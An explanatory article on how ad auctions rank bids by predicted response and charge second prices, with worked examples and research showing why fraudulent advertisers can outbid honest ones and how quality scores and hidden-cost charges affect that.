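# How revenue-optimizing ad systems come to favour fraudulent advertisers without intent

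## How do ad platforms decide which advertisement a person sees?

Google, Facebook, Instagram and most other large online platforms charge users little or nothing and earn their money by selling advertising space. A newspaper sells space at a listed price through staff who can read the ad first, whereas the platforms sell it by ad auction. Each time a page or feed loads, software runs an auction among advertisers who submitted their instructions in advance. It decides which ad will appear and what its advertiser will pay before the person notices any delay.

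Some advertisers are fraudulent, meaning that they pay to show real people ads meant to cheat them. Examples include a shop that takes the money and ships nothing, or an investment scheme that consists of a web page and a phone number. This is different from click fraud, in which someone generates fake clicks so that an advertiser pays for visits no real person made. The victim of click fraud is the platform's own customer, who has every reason to complain and ask for the money back. A fraudulent advertiser is also the platform's customer, but the victim is a member of the public who never paid the platform anything.

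Platforms forbid fraudulent ads and remove many of them, but reviewers and filters miss some. Those ads then compete with honest ones under rules designed to earn revenue. Whether a system that optimizes revenue can select fraudsters without anyone intending it depends on the arithmetic of the auction, which the platforms publish in outline.

### From millions of ads to one

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes how Facebook and Instagram select ads. An advertiser chooses a business objective, such as website visits or app downloads, then the target audience and the ad's content. When a person who fits that audience scrolls towards an ad slot, Meta's software gathers the ads that could fill it and enters them in an auction.

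Meta (2024) reported that its system chooses from tens of millions of candidate ads. A first stage of machine-learning software, known as retrieval, cuts these to a few thousand, and larger models then score the remaining ads and pick the final set. Generative AI is adding to the number of candidates. Meta counted more than a million advertisers who had used its generative AI tools to make more than 15 million ads in one month. No employee could compare that many ads in the fraction of a second available.

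On a search engine, a query triggers the ad auction. Google's *The ad auction* uses the example of a search for "pizza delivery". Google finds the ads whose keywords match the phrase closely enough and removes ineligible ones, such as those aimed at another country or those it has disapproved. It then drops any ad that ranks too low to show and orders the rest on the page. The next search for "pizza delivery" starts a new auction, which may have a different result.

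A ban on fraud applies at the eligibility step, where Google excludes disapproved ads before ranking the rest. A fraudulent ad that nobody has caught is ranked alongside legitimate ads, and whether it is shown then depends on its score.

### Bid, predicted response and ranking score

The first search auction, which GoTo.com started in 1998, required advertisers to bid a separate price for each position on the page. The industry soon replaced that design with one in which the advertiser bids a single amount per click and pays only when someone clicks (Kelly, Key and Walton, 2014, *Efficient Advert Assignment*). The platform multiplies each bid by its estimate of the chance of a click, then places the ads down the page from the highest product to the lowest.

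The multiplication is there because a bid per click is only a conditional promise. An advertiser who offers $5 a click for an ad that nobody clicks is offering the platform nothing. So the platform needs a predicted response rate, its estimate of the chance that a person will click, buy or do whatever else the advertiser pays for. The number by which it orders the ads, the ranking score, is in its simplest form:

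ranking score = bid × predicted response rate

In a simple example, two honest shops, A and B, want the same spot in a feed. Shop A earns a $15 margin on each sale, and 4% of the people who click on its ad buy something. A click is therefore worth $15 × 0.04, or $0.60, to A. Shop B also sells to 4% of the people who click, but its margin is $12, so a click is worth $0.48 to B. Each shop bids what a click is worth to it. People click on either ad 2% of the time, or 20 times per thousand views.

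| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin per sale | $15 | $12 |
| Share of clicks that end in a sale | 4% | 4% |
| Value of a click, and so the bid | $0.60 | $0.48 |
| Share of views that end in a click | 2% | 2% |
| Ranking score per thousand views | $12.00 | $9.60 |

Shop A wins because it bid more and the two click rates are equal. But a higher click rate can outweigh a lower bid. If B improved its photographs and its click rate rose to 3%, it would score 30 × $0.48, or $14.40, and beat A while still bidding 12 cents less per click.

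### What the winner pays

Under second-price payment, the winner pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up. In the original case, where both ads have a 2% click rate, A was willing to pay $12.00 per thousand views but pays $9.60, or $0.48 for each of the 20 clicks. A's expected margin on those clicks is $12.00, so it keeps $2.40 after paying for the ad. B's ad isn't shown, so B pays nothing and makes no sales.

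For auctions with several positions, the industry uses the term "generalized second price", which Kelly and colleagues define as the smallest price per click that would have won the same position. The economist Susan Athey, in *Pricing in Search Advertising*, calculates it by dividing the score of the next ad down by the winner's predicted click rate. A high click rate therefore both raises an ad's score and lowers the price of each click. In the variant where B wins with a 3% click rate, B must match A's $12.00 over 30 clicks and so pays $0.40 per click, although A had offered $0.60.

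The rule is meant to give A no reason to bid more or less than a click is worth, because A's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If A bid $0.50, it would still win and pay $0.48, but at $0.45 it would lose a spot that would have made it money. Bidding $0.70 changes the result only if A needs a bid between $0.60 and $0.70 to beat a rival, and then A pays more than the click is worth. The example can therefore set each bid equal to the value of a click. This reasoning holds exactly for a single spot and less exactly for a page with several.

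Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives an example that uses only scores. Five advertisers have scores of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs at least 40 to appear above the search results and at least 8 to appear below them. The advertiser with 80 pays just enough to beat 50. The advertiser with 50 has no competitor below it that qualifies for the top positions, so it pays just enough to meet the minimum of 40. The advertisers with 30 and 10 appear below the results, where the first pays just enough to beat 10 and the second pays just enough to meet the minimum of 8. The advertiser with 5 is below that minimum, so its ad does not appear.

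The reserve price is the least an advertiser must pay to be shown at all. If B had stayed away and the platform had set a reserve of $5 per thousand views, A would have paid $5. If B had bid but the reserve had been $10, B's $9.60 would have been too low and A would have paid $10. According to Athey, reserve prices determine the price of a substantial portion of clicks. Google's *Ad Rank thresholds* explains that the company sets the minimum separately for each auction and makes it higher for lower-quality ads.

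Real pricing departs from the textbook in several ways. Google tells advertisers that two ads with similar scores have similar chances of winning a position, and that as the gap widens, the higher-scoring ad wins more often but may also pay more per click. For ads placed on other people's websites, Google's *About the ad auction* states only that the highest net bid wins and that the winner never pays more than it bid. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers, is vaguer still, describing the actual cost per result as "usually around or less than" the bid.

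The outcome for the two shops does not depend much on these details. If the platform charged A its own bid, A would stop bidding $0.60 and look for the lowest bid that still beat B, which is just over $0.48. A would again pay about $9.60.

### The rules that Meta and Google publish

Meta calls its ranking score "total value". Advertisers usually write the rule like this:

total value = (advertiser bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

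Meta calls the predicted response rate the "estimated action rate", and the action can be a click, a video view or a purchase. Meta confirms the multiplication in its 2023 paper and adds that the auction "takes into account ad quality". The ad with the greatest total value appears. If quality is added to the product, it works like money credited to the ad or charged against it. If Meta marked A's ad down by $3 per thousand views, A would score $9.00 and B would get the spot.

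A quality score is a platform's rating of an ad, based on predicted response, relevance and user feedback. It raises or lowers the ad's ranking score. Instagram's help page lists some of the factors in Meta's version: whether people view or hide the ad, and signs of low quality such as sensationalized language, too much text in the image, or "engagement bait" (posts that beg for likes and comments). Instagram also warns on the same page that the company may make adjustments that affect who wins and at what price.

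Google's equivalent of total value is Ad Rank. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors: the bid, the quality of the ad and its landing page (the page that opens after a click), the minimum thresholds, the closeness of the competition, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. Context covers the search terms, the person's location, the device and the time of day. Google does not publish the formula that combines the six factors.

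Google shows advertisers a Quality Score from 1 to 10, which its *About Quality Score for search campaigns* describes as a diagnostic tool and not an input to the auction. Each auction instead uses a fresh assessment of much the same things: the expected click rate, how closely the ad fits the intent of the search, and how useful the landing page is. The sales an advertiser reports do not affect this assessment, according to Google's *About ad quality*. The platform is mostly judging the ad and its landing page, which it can do before anyone knows whether the goods arrived.

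### When the platform does the bidding

Most advertisers no longer work out their own bids, as the shops have done so far. By 2021 more than 80% of Google's advertisers used automated bidding, according to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*. The advertiser states a goal and a budget, and the platform bids on its behalf.

*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) divides the arrangement into three parts: advertisers who set goals and limits, a software agent for each advertiser that turns those into bids, and the auctions in which the agents bid. A common limit is a target cost per acquisition, which caps the average amount the advertiser will spend to get one sale. Shop A could enter $15, the most it can spend on a sale without losing money. A simple agent would multiply that by the 4% chance that a click leads to a sale and bid $0.60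 per click, as before. It could also work from views instead of clicks. The chance that a view ends in a sale is 2% × 4%, or 0.08%, so a thousand views at $15 a sale again score $12.00.

Automation lets the agent base each bid on a prediction about the individual person instead of an average. If the platform predicts that a person who clicks has an 8% chance of buying, the agent bids $1.20 for that person's click. For someone with a 1% chance, it bids $0.15. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists the signals used in these predictions, including the device, browser, city, hour, exact words of the search and whether the person has visited the advertiser's site before. The shopkeeper could not have set these bids by hand, because much of this information is available only to the platform.

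Meta's *Bid Strategy* describes several ways for advertisers to delegate bidding. With the least restrictive, Meta looks for the cheapest results and raises the bid as needed, and the advertiser has no control over the cost. An advertiser can instead cap the bid or give Meta an average cost per result to aim for. An advertiser that sends Meta the value of each transaction can also set a minimum return, such as $1.50 of sales for each dollar of advertising.

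Automated bidding complicates the claim that no advertiser gains by misreporting. Alimohammadi and colleagues construct a second-price example in which an advertiser wins three searches by reporting half its real budget, but would win only two by reporting it honestly. They also prove that first-price and second-price auctions produce the same winners and payments in a model with two automated bidders and very many small searches. Both results are theoretical, and neither changes the ranking of the two shops.

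The important change for fraud is that the platform now produces the bid as well as the predicted response rate. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and ongoing reports of sales, which show that somebody paid but not what the buyer received.

### In what sense the auction optimizes revenue

Kelly and colleagues describe the platform's task as assigning ads to positions so that the sum of the bids, each weighted by its chance of a click, is as large as possible. With one position to fill, the platform chooses the ad with the highest ranking score. But the sum measures what advertisers are willing to pay, and under second-price payment the platform collects less. Shop A was willing to pay $12.00, but the platform collected $9.60.

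The gap can widen as predictions improve. In an example adapted from Athey, two advertisers each bid $0.50 per click, and viewers click on each ad 2% of the time. The platform earns $10 per thousand views whichever ad wins. Suppose it then learns that half the audience clicks on the first ad 3% of the time and the second 1% of the time, while the other half does the reverse. It now shows each person the ad they are more likely to click, and clicks rise by half. But revenue falls to $5 per thousand views, because the winner only has to pay enough to beat the runner-up's score of $5.

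Platforms therefore adjust the settings around the ranking rule. Athey, who worked at Microsoft as well as Harvard, describes a "marketplace management team" that "tunes dials", such as reserve prices, the number of ad positions and the quality formula, to balance users, advertisers and revenue. If the platform cuts shop A's score by a tenth, the score drops to $10.80 and still beats shop B's, but A now pays $0.533 per click instead of $0.48, and the platform earns $10.67 per thousand views. A "revenue-optimizing" ad system consists of a rule that picks the ad with the highest weighted bid and a company that tunes the rule with its income in mind.

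Meta describes the aim more generously, as maximizing total value "for both people and the advertisers". The formula counts value to people only through the quality score and the estimated action rate, which treats a likely click or purchase as a sign of interest. Shop A's $0.60 bid came from an honest margin on goods that people wanted, but the bid doesn't show that. An advertiser who could make $0.60 per click by cheating the people who clicked would bid the same amount.

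## Can fraudulent advertisers outbid honest ones, and do they?

How much a fraudulent advertiser can afford to bid depends on what it earns from a click. For any advertiser that sells something, the most it can pay per click without losing money is:

value of a click = share of clicks that end in a sale × (revenue per sale − cost per sale)

The cost covers everything except the ad: the goods, postage, card fees and refunds. For shop A, the difference in brackets is its $15 margin, which gives the $0.60 bid.

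### What a click is worth to a fraudster

Fraud raises this figure mainly by cutting the cost per sale. A seller that ships nothing doesn't have to make or buy goods, and it pays few refunds if most victims never ask for one. It also spends nothing on protecting its reputation, because it plans to change its name once complaints pile up.

Suppose a fraudster, F, joins the auction between shops A and B. F advertises an item for $60, takes the money and ships nothing. It spends $6 per sale on card fees and the fake website. Only 2% of the people who click on its ad buy, half the rate of the honest shops, because some sense that something is wrong. A click is still worth 2% of $54, or $1.08, to F.

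| | Shop A | Fraudster F |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue less cost per sale | $15 | $54 |
| Share of clicks that end in a sale | 4% | 2% |
| Value of a click, and so the bid | $0.60 | $1.08 |
| Share of views that end in a click | 2% | 2% |
| Ranking score per thousand views | $12.00 | $21.60 |

F wins and pays $12.00 per thousand views, just enough to beat A. Without F, shop A would have won and paid $9.60, so the platform earns $2.40 more. Of every thousand people who see the ad, 20 click and on average 0.4 buy, so victims lose $24, which the ranking score doesn't include. Of that $24, the platform gets $12.00, F's other costs take $2.40, and F keeps $9.60.

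*ScamWorld* (2026), a study of how AI agents behave on scam websites, documents a real shop much like F. The shop posed as the supermarket chain ALDI, offered a television on wheels for $86.53 and bought the top sponsored slot on Google Search. According to Google's own AI overview, ALDI sells no such television.

*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) describes each bidder by two numbers: *v*, what winning is worth to the bidder, and *e*, the effect on people who are not bidding. A standard auction picks the highest *v* regardless of *e*. Because *e* can be arbitrarily negative, so can *v* + *e*, the paper's measure of the outcome for everyone. For F the sum is $21.60 − $24, or −$2.40 per thousand views. This net loss is only the $2.40 F spent on running the fraud, because the rest of the victims' money was transferred, not lost. For shop A the sum is at least $12.00. The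 harm can also exceed the money taken, as in one of the paper's examples, an ad for a scam medication that can also damage buyers' health.

### Refunds, bans and replacement accounts

Refunds quickly reduce the value of a click because each one cancels a whole sale. If one victim in ten got the $60 back, F would clear an average of $48 per sale instead of $54, and a click would be worth $0.96. But F would lose the spot to A only if more than 40% of victims recovered their money.

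Records from some real frauds show far lower rates. *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues, 2011) examined servers belonging to three businesses that sold fake antivirus programs, which report invented infections and charge for removing them. The businesses took more than $130 million between 2008 and 2010, mostly at prices between $50 and $100. A little over 2% of installations led to a sale, though many victims had arrived through hacked computers or rigged search results rather than ads. The businesses refunded 3% to 8.5% of sales, and banks reversed roughly another 1% to 2% after customers disputed the payment (a chargeback). Krebs on Security (2010) reported from another set of leaked documents that 367 of more than 2,000 victims in one wave of fake antivirus sales tried to reverse the charge, as did 163 of 1,678 in the next.

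A second and probably more important effect of chargebacks is that a business with too many of them can lose the ability to take cards. In March 2009 a payment processor froze the largest of the three businesses' accounts for about a month. The business then gave more refunds, and its chargebacks fell. Stone-Gross and colleagues concluded that the fraudsters refunded just enough buyers to stay under the processors' limits. They also found that processors may charge risky merchants close to 15% of each transaction. If F paid that on top of its other costs, a click would still be worth $0.90.

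A ban, by contrast, ends a fraudster's run without changing what each click was worth, and the fraudster then has to decide whether to buy another account. In the example, F clears $0.48 on each click after paying the platform $0.60. If a replacement account cost $50, F would recover the money after 105 clicks, or a little over 5,000 views. F will therefore give up only if bans come very early or new accounts are expensive.

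Fraudsters rent, buy or steal replacement accounts. Dekker (2025), in *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads*, found people renting out and reselling Google advertising accounts that had already passed the company's identity check. Fraudsters who hijack an account can bid with an honest advertiser's money. AdExchanger's *People Managing Google Ad Campaigns Are Getting Their Accounts Seized By Scammers* describes thieves who use a hijacked account to buy more fraudulent search ads, or sell its login details.

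Leaked accounts from investment scams indicate more directly how much fraudsters will pay to find victims. Qurium (2025), which investigates online abuse, analysed records from a network of call centres in Israel, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Ukraine. The call centres paid outside marketers, who ran social media ads with fake celebrity endorsements, roughly $1,000 for each victim who made a first deposit. In the records Qurium published, that deposit was $250. Paying four times the first deposit makes sense only if the callers expect to take much more later. The marketers received at least 10% of the takings, which suggests that an average victim lost up to about $10,000.

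According to Qurium, 7% of the people who signed up later deposited money. At $1,000 per depositor, each sign-up was worth about $70 to the marketer. If we assume that one click in 20 led to a sign-up, the marketer could pay up to $3.50 a click. Shop A would need a margin of $87.50 per sale to match that.

### Adverse selection

Economists call this adverse selection, in which a market's rules attract or keep the worse participants because buyers cannot see quality. George Akerlof described it in 1970 using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the share of bad cars rises and buyers offer even less. In an ad auction, honest sellers drop out because fraudsters have driven up the cost of reaching customers, but the underlying cause is still the buyers' ignorance. If people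 could recognize F's ad as a fraud, nobody would buy and F's clicks would be worth nothing.

In the 1970s, the economist Phillip Nelson argued instead that better firms should advertise more, because their customers come back. Shop A could include the profit from later orders in the value of a click. If those orders added $12 per new customer, a click would be worth 4% of $27, or $1.08, to A, and A and F would tie. Richard Schmalensee replied in 1978 that under some conditions the worse firms advertise more. Which argument holds in a particular market depends largely on how well and how soon customers can judge what they are buying.

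Animesh, Ramachandran and Viswanathan (2010), in *Quality Uncertainty and the Performance of Online Sponsored Search Markets*, tested this on search ads. For 60 days in late 2004, they recorded the order of the ads for 27 products and services on Yahoo and Google. Buyers can judge the quality of some, such as books and televisions, before buying. They can judge others, such as cruises, only after using them, and they may never be sure how good a psychic or a tax adviser is. The researchers measured each seller's quality mainly by traffic to its website, and checked the results against links from other sites and customer ratings.

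At the time, Yahoo ranked ads by bid alone. Animesh and colleagues found that on Yahoo, better sellers of easily judged goods ranked higher, but among sellers of services that are hard to judge, such as psychics and tax advisers, the worse ones ranked higher. The pattern was strongest near the top of the page. On Google, which also weighed how often people clicked, better sellers ranked higher in all three groups. Website traffic is a crude measure of quality, and a tax adviser whose site gets few visits is not necessarily a fraudster. Still, the Yahoo result is what adverse selection would produce where customers cannot judge what they buy.

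Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* uses an original dataset on website safety, a measure closer to fraud. Search ads tended to lead to less safe sites than the ordinary results for the same searches. Sites with a well-known "trust" certificate were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Neither comparison includes bids, so we can't tell from them whether the unsafe sites won ad placements by paying more.

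### Two years of fraud on Bing

Studying bids and payments requires a platform's own records. *Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud* (DeBlasio, Guha and colleagues, 2017) uses more than two years of records from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The study is about a decade old, and its percentages describe only Bing at that time. It is useful because it compares what fraudulent and honest advertisers bid, what they paid and how often people clicked their ads.

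The researchers counted an advertiser as fraudulent if Bing had shut down its whole account for policy violations. This definition includes some advertisers who cheated only Bing, by paying with stolen cards, and leaves out any that Bing never caught. The researchers thought that late detection alone might make their counts of fraudulent activity too low by a factor of two or more.

Generally, more than a third of each day's new accounts were fraudulent, rising to more than half by the end of the period. Bing closed 35% of the fraudulent accounts before they had shown an ad, and the median fraudulent account lasted less than a day. Most of those that did post ads lasted less than eight hours after the first one, and Bing closed 90% of them within four days.

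In most periods, a tenth of the fraudulent advertisers received more than 95% of clicks on fraudulent ads and accounted for 80% to 90% of the spending. An average over all fraudulent accounts therefore mostly reflects the unsuccessful ones.

DeBlasio and colleagues found no significant difference between the bids of fraudulent and honest advertisers on Bing, apart from some fraudulent advertisers whom Bing caught quickly. They had expected fraudulent advertisers to bid more. The median advertiser in both groups set a maximum bid equal to Bing's default. On the more precise kinds of keyword match, only 17% of fraudulent advertisers bid above the default, about half the share among honest ones. Fraudulent ads also drew slightly fewer clicks than honest ads. Fewer clicks alone would not have stopped F, which would still beat shop A if only 1.2% of viewers clicked on its ad, but F could not win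 without its high bid.

Many fraudsters on Bing probably didn't bid like F because they had much less to spend than the maximum the formula gives. Most of them seem to have worked through affiliate programmes, which pay a commission for each click or sale sent to another business, so someone else kept the larger share of the proceeds. An advertiser who loses the account within hours also has little time to find the best bid. The researchers thought that Bing's defences had, over time, pushed successful fraudsters into behaving like legitimate advertisers.

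### The biggest spenders

As the formula predicts, the fraudulent advertisers who spent the most paid more per click than almost anyone else on Bing, regularly several tens of dollars, and their ads drew slightly more clicks than honest ones. Many sold products priced above $100. At $30 a click, an advertiser that sold to one in ten of the people who clicked would need $300 from each sale to break even, so only a very profitable business could keep paying that much.

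Technical-support scams were such a business. The ads offered help with printers, routers or antivirus software and urged people to phone a number. Victims paid hundreds of dollars for a single call. In the first quarter of the study's second year, 14 fraudulent advertisers survived long enough to spend more than $100,000 each, and 11 of them sold technical support. Technical support was also the business of 81 of the 134 that spent more than $10,000.

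In 2016 Bing banned all ads for third-party technical support. Until then it had only forbidden such advertisers to imply a false connection with another company. According to Search Engine Land's *Bing rejected 130M ads in 2016, including 17M tech support scam ads*, the company had found it hard to tell good providers from bad ones. Spending by fraudsters in that category fell steeply after the ban, and DeBlasio and colleagues saw no other measure with so large an effect. The ban also removed ads from honest repair businesses.

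Fraudsters also tended to crowd into the same few markets. More than 90% of the median fraudulent advertiser's ads appeared next to another fraudster's ad, and about 99% of fraudulent advertisers' total spending went on auctions where this happened. When fraudsters competed with each other, they paid roughly twice as much per click.

In the example, F pays only $12.00 under second-price payment because the runner-up is an honest shop with a thin margin. If a second fraudster with the same costs and takings joined in, F would have to pay $21.60. The platform would then collect $21.60 of the victims' $24, and F would have nothing left after its $2.40 of costs. Competition among fraudsters therefore moves the proceeds from them to the platform without protecting the public.

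Fraud also hurt honest advertisers in those markets. Their chance of getting the top position fell from about 20% to about 10% when a fraudulent ad was on the page, and the larger ones typically paid around 30% more per click. But few honest advertisers were in those markets. Less than 0.6% of the median honest advertiser's ads appeared alongside a fraudulent one, and in most countries well under 2% of searches produced a fraudulent ad. The researchers concluded that for most advertisers fraud was "a relatively benign nuisance". They were judging the damage to advertisers and did not measure the losses of people who phoned the support lines.

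### When the fraudster doesn't pay

The platform profits from F because F pays its bill. Suppose F uses a stolen card instead, and the card's owner has the charge reversed. The platform then collects nothing for a thousand views that would have brought in $9.60 from shop A. That loss cancels the gain from four fraudsters who do pay, at $2.40 each. In this example, the platform profits from fraud only if more than four in five fraudsters pay what they owe.

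A fraudster who never intends to pay can ignore the formula and bid any amount. Stolen cards were common enough on Bing that fraud cost Microsoft millions of dollars a month, according to DeBlasio and colleagues. Apart from any concern for users, Microsoft had a good financial reason to catch these advertisers, and a good way to do it, since card networks report reversed charges.

The most prolific fraudsters, by contrast, paid very large bills over long periods, so they were unlikely to be using stolen cards. A reversed charge exposes an advertiser who cheats the platform, but no similar signal exposes one who pays on time and cheats the public. A platform that relies heavily on payment problems to find fraud will therefore tend to keep the fraudsters who pay their bills. Bans partly offset this, because Bing could block a banned advertiser's payment cards. DeBlasio and colleagues argue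 that anyone who wanted to return then needed many genuine cards or had to start using stolen ones.

### Newer measurements of search ads

More recent studies mostly use data collected from outside the platforms. Dekker ran searches for 605 brands on Google over 24 days, collected 52,000 ads and flagged 7.9% as abusive. The great majority of those came from marketers who bought ads on a brand's name and sent people to the brand's real website through a link that earned a commission. That costs the brand money but does not cheat the person who clicks. Only 84 of the 52,000 ads (0.16%) led to web addresses that security services had listed as malicious. Such lists miss new scams, and the software used to collect the ads may not have been shown every page a victim would see, so 0.16% is better read as a minimum.

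Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, more than 4 million of them for scam-related activity, according to Newsday. Bing banned 175,000 advertisers in 2016. These totals depend on how many accounts fraudsters open as well as how many a platform catches, and they don't show how long each account ran. Researchers at New York University and Radboud University searched 188,000 software ads in Google's public archive for scareware, which frightens people into installing or buying a program. Reporting an ad to Google did not necessarily stop the ad or the website behind it, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*.

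None of these newer sources includes bids or prices. They confirm that fraudulent ads still get through on search engines, and the ad for the fake ALDI shop took the top slot. Only the platforms can check whether today's fraudsters get there by outbidding honest sellers, as the biggest-spending fraudsters on Bing did.

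## Do quality scores keep fraud out?

F beats shop A in the example because the platform ranks both ads by bid and click rate alone. A quality score could reverse that. On Meta, where ad quality adds to the score or subtracts from it, a deduction of more than $9.60 per thousand views would bring F's $21.60 below A's $12.00. On a platform that multiplies the score by quality, a cut of about 45% would do the same. Whether F gets a penalty that large depends on what the platform can observe.

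### What goes into the score

Much of a quality score depends on what happens just after an ad appears. Google grades an advertiser's expected click rate, relevance and landing page as above average, average or below average, compared with other advertisers whose ads appeared for the same search in the previous 90 days. A seller doesn't have to be honest to do well on any of the three. An ad for a fake ALDI shop fits a search for ALDI very well, and a careful copy of a real shop's page is as easy to use as the original. The comparison with other advertisers may not help either, because in the markets where fraudsters crowded together on Bing, such a grade would have compared them largely with each other.

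Meta's checks focus on ads that irritate people. Instagram lists signs of low quality, and Jon Loomer (2025), a commentator on Meta advertising, adds withheld information, clickbait and visitors who leave the landing page immediately. Meta separately forbids ads that lead to pages with little original content and a lot of low-quality advertising. F's page has none of these faults, since it offers a single item and a working checkout.

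People who recognize F's ad as fraudulent have little effect on its score. A few may hide or report it, but most will scroll past, and the platform can't distinguish them from people who didn't want the item.

Victims help F at first, because the platform records each one as a click followed by a purchase, which is the best result an ad can have. They find out about the fraud only when the parcel fails to arrive. If F promises delivery in two weeks and its ad gets a million views in that time, about 400 people will have paid F a total of $24,000 before the first of them has a reason to complain. F keeps $9,600 of that, and a replacement account costs it $50.

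Investment fraud is even harder to observe. In the call-centre scams that Qurium investigated, the platform could record the click and perhaps the sign-up, but the deposits came later. A victim who thinks their first $250 is growing sees nothing to report, and by the time the money is gone, the ad may have stopped running.

Many victims never complain to anyone. In the fake antivirus records that Krebs on Security described, fewer than one victim in five tried to reverse the charge. Those who do complain may get no response. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these, according to internal documents reviewed by Reuters (Horwitz, 2025). The rate for reports about ads may have been different.

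### How a false promise earns a discount

F can also improve its score by lying. Suppose it rewrites its ad to claim that the $60 item normally costs $300, and the click rate rises from 2% to 3%. If 2% of the people who click still buy, the figures per thousand views change as follows:

| | Original ad | Ad with the false discount |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 30 |
| F's ranking score | $21.60 | $32.40 |
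| Price per click | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Platform's revenue | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Victims' losses | $24.00 | $36.00 |
| F's profit | $9.60 | $20.40 |

F still only has to match A's $12.00, but that now buys 30 clicks, so each click costs F a third less than before. Shop A can't make the same offer without lying or selling at a loss. At its bid of $0.60, Shop A would win the spot back only if more than 5.4% of viewers clicked.

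Google tells advertisers that higher-quality ads typically cost less per click, while a low-quality ad may cost close to the advertiser's maximum even when there is little competition. This discount makes sense among honest sellers, because a high click rate usually means that people want what the ad offers. But a platform that rewards clicks also rewards false claims that attract them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

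*Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions* (Stourm and Bax, 2017) cites a study of ads in Yahoo's mobile news stream, which found that the quarter of ads with the highest click rates contained the largest share of highly offensive ones. An offensive ad need not be fraudulent, but a system that relied on clicks alone would have promoted these ads.

### When bad feedback works

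Feedback does lower the ranking of ads that people recognise as bad. In June 2018, Facebook began letting people review sellers they had bought from through an ad. According to Fortune (2018), buyers had told the company about ads that gave inaccurate shipping times, misdescribed the goods or had unclear return policies. Facebook planned to direct repeat offenders to its guidelines before taking harsher action.

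Meta now turns those reviews into a score from 0 to 5. Birch, a vendor of advertising tools, explains that Meta asks buyers whether the product arrived, how good it was, how fast it came and how the seller treated them. Meta warns a business when its score falls to 3 or below. A business that scores between 1 and 2 reaches fewer people for the same ad budget, and one that scores below 1 can no longer advertise.

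Such a survey is much better evidence than a click because it covers what happened after the sale. F would score very badly if it kept one account long enough for the answers to come in. The score may hurt an honest shop with slow deliveries more than it hurts F, because the shop can't abandon its name and regular customers. The questions also suit shops better than investment schemes, whose victims don't expect a delivery.

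### Charging for an ad's hidden cost

Economists have a more exact way to include bad ads in an auction. In *Ad Auction Design and User Experience* (2007), Zoë Abrams and Michael Schwarz proposed that the platform estimate how much future revenue it will lose by showing an ad, because people who dislike the ad may visit less or click less. The platform subtracts this hidden cost from the advertiser's bid before it ranks the ads, and the winner then has to cover its own hidden cost. Stourm and Bax set out the rule for a single ad slot:

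adjusted bid = bid − hidden cost

price = runner-up's adjusted bid + winner's hidden cost

The bids here are per view, so they correspond to the ranking scores in the example. Stourm and Bax compare the charge to a Pigovian tax, which makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others. They argue that the charge works better than a ban on annoying ads, because under a ban advertisers will make their ads as annoying as the rules allow.

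Suppose that F's ad costs the platform $3 of future revenue per thousand views and that the honest shops' ads cost it nothing. F's adjusted bid is $18.60, so it still beats A's $12.00. It now pays $15.00 instead of $12.00, and its profit falls from $9.60 to $6.60. The outcome changes only with a much larger charge:

| Charge to F per thousand views | F's adjusted bid | Winner | Winner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
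| $0 | $21.60 | F | $12.00 |
| $3 | $18.60 | F | $15.00 |
| $10 | $11.60 | A | $11.60 |
| $24 | −$2.40 | A | $9.60 |

F loses the auction once the charge exceeds $9.60. If the charge is $24, the amount its victims lose, F's adjusted bid is negative, so the rule would exclude F even if nobody else bid.

For ads that are merely annoying, the rule can benefit everyone. In an example by Stourm and Bax with ten advertisers, the highest bidder offers 6.04, but its ad will cost the platform 2.20 in future revenue. In an ordinary auction, that advertiser wins and pays the runner-up's bid of 5.57, which leaves the platform with 3.37 after the later loss. Under the rule, the winner is an advertiser who bid only 4.50 but whose ad people slightly like, and the platform ends up with 3.84. This winner makes a profit of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the winner of the ordinary auction.

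Advertisers as a group don't always gain, which matters because they can move their budgets to another platform. Stourm and Bax find that advertisers need more competition to benefit when the highest bidders also have the most annoying ads. In one version of their model, the hidden cost mixes a part proportional to the bid with a random part. If the proportional part is half the bid and makes up half of the mix, advertisers benefit when about five of them compete. If it makes up 80% of the mix, about 16 are needed. A sample of about 83,500 auctions on a Microsoft exchange had six bidders on average and never more than 15. When the hidden cost is exactly proportional to the bid, the ranking doesn't change, and the same ad wins at a higher price.

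### The platform's loss and the users' loss

The hidden cost in this rule is the revenue the platform itself loses. F's victims lose $24 per thousand views no matter how much future business the platform loses, and they get none of the $15.00 that F pays.

These two losses can differ greatly. F's ad finds 0.4 buyers per thousand views, so if only the victims change their habits, a hidden cost of $3 per thousand views means that each victim brings the platform $7.50 less in future. That figure would have to exceed $24 to push F out of the auction, and reach $60 to match what each victim lost. Many victims will keep using the platform as before, either because they blame the shop or because their friends are there.

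Apart from fines and damage to its reputation, a platform also can't lose more from one person's departure than it would ever have earned from that person, while a victim can lose a lifetime's savings. In Qurium's records, an average victim may have lost up to about $10,000, probably far more than a platform earns from one person in many years. The more a fraud takes from each victim, the smaller the share of the harm that the hidden cost can account for.

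Stourm and Bax prove that their rule never picks an ad with a higher hidden cost than the ad the ordinary auction would have picked. When their rule changes the winner, the new winner can't have bid more than the old one, so it must have won because of a smaller deduction. They treat this as an improvement for viewers, which is reasonable if the platform's loss rises and falls with viewers' annoyance, but with fraud it may not.

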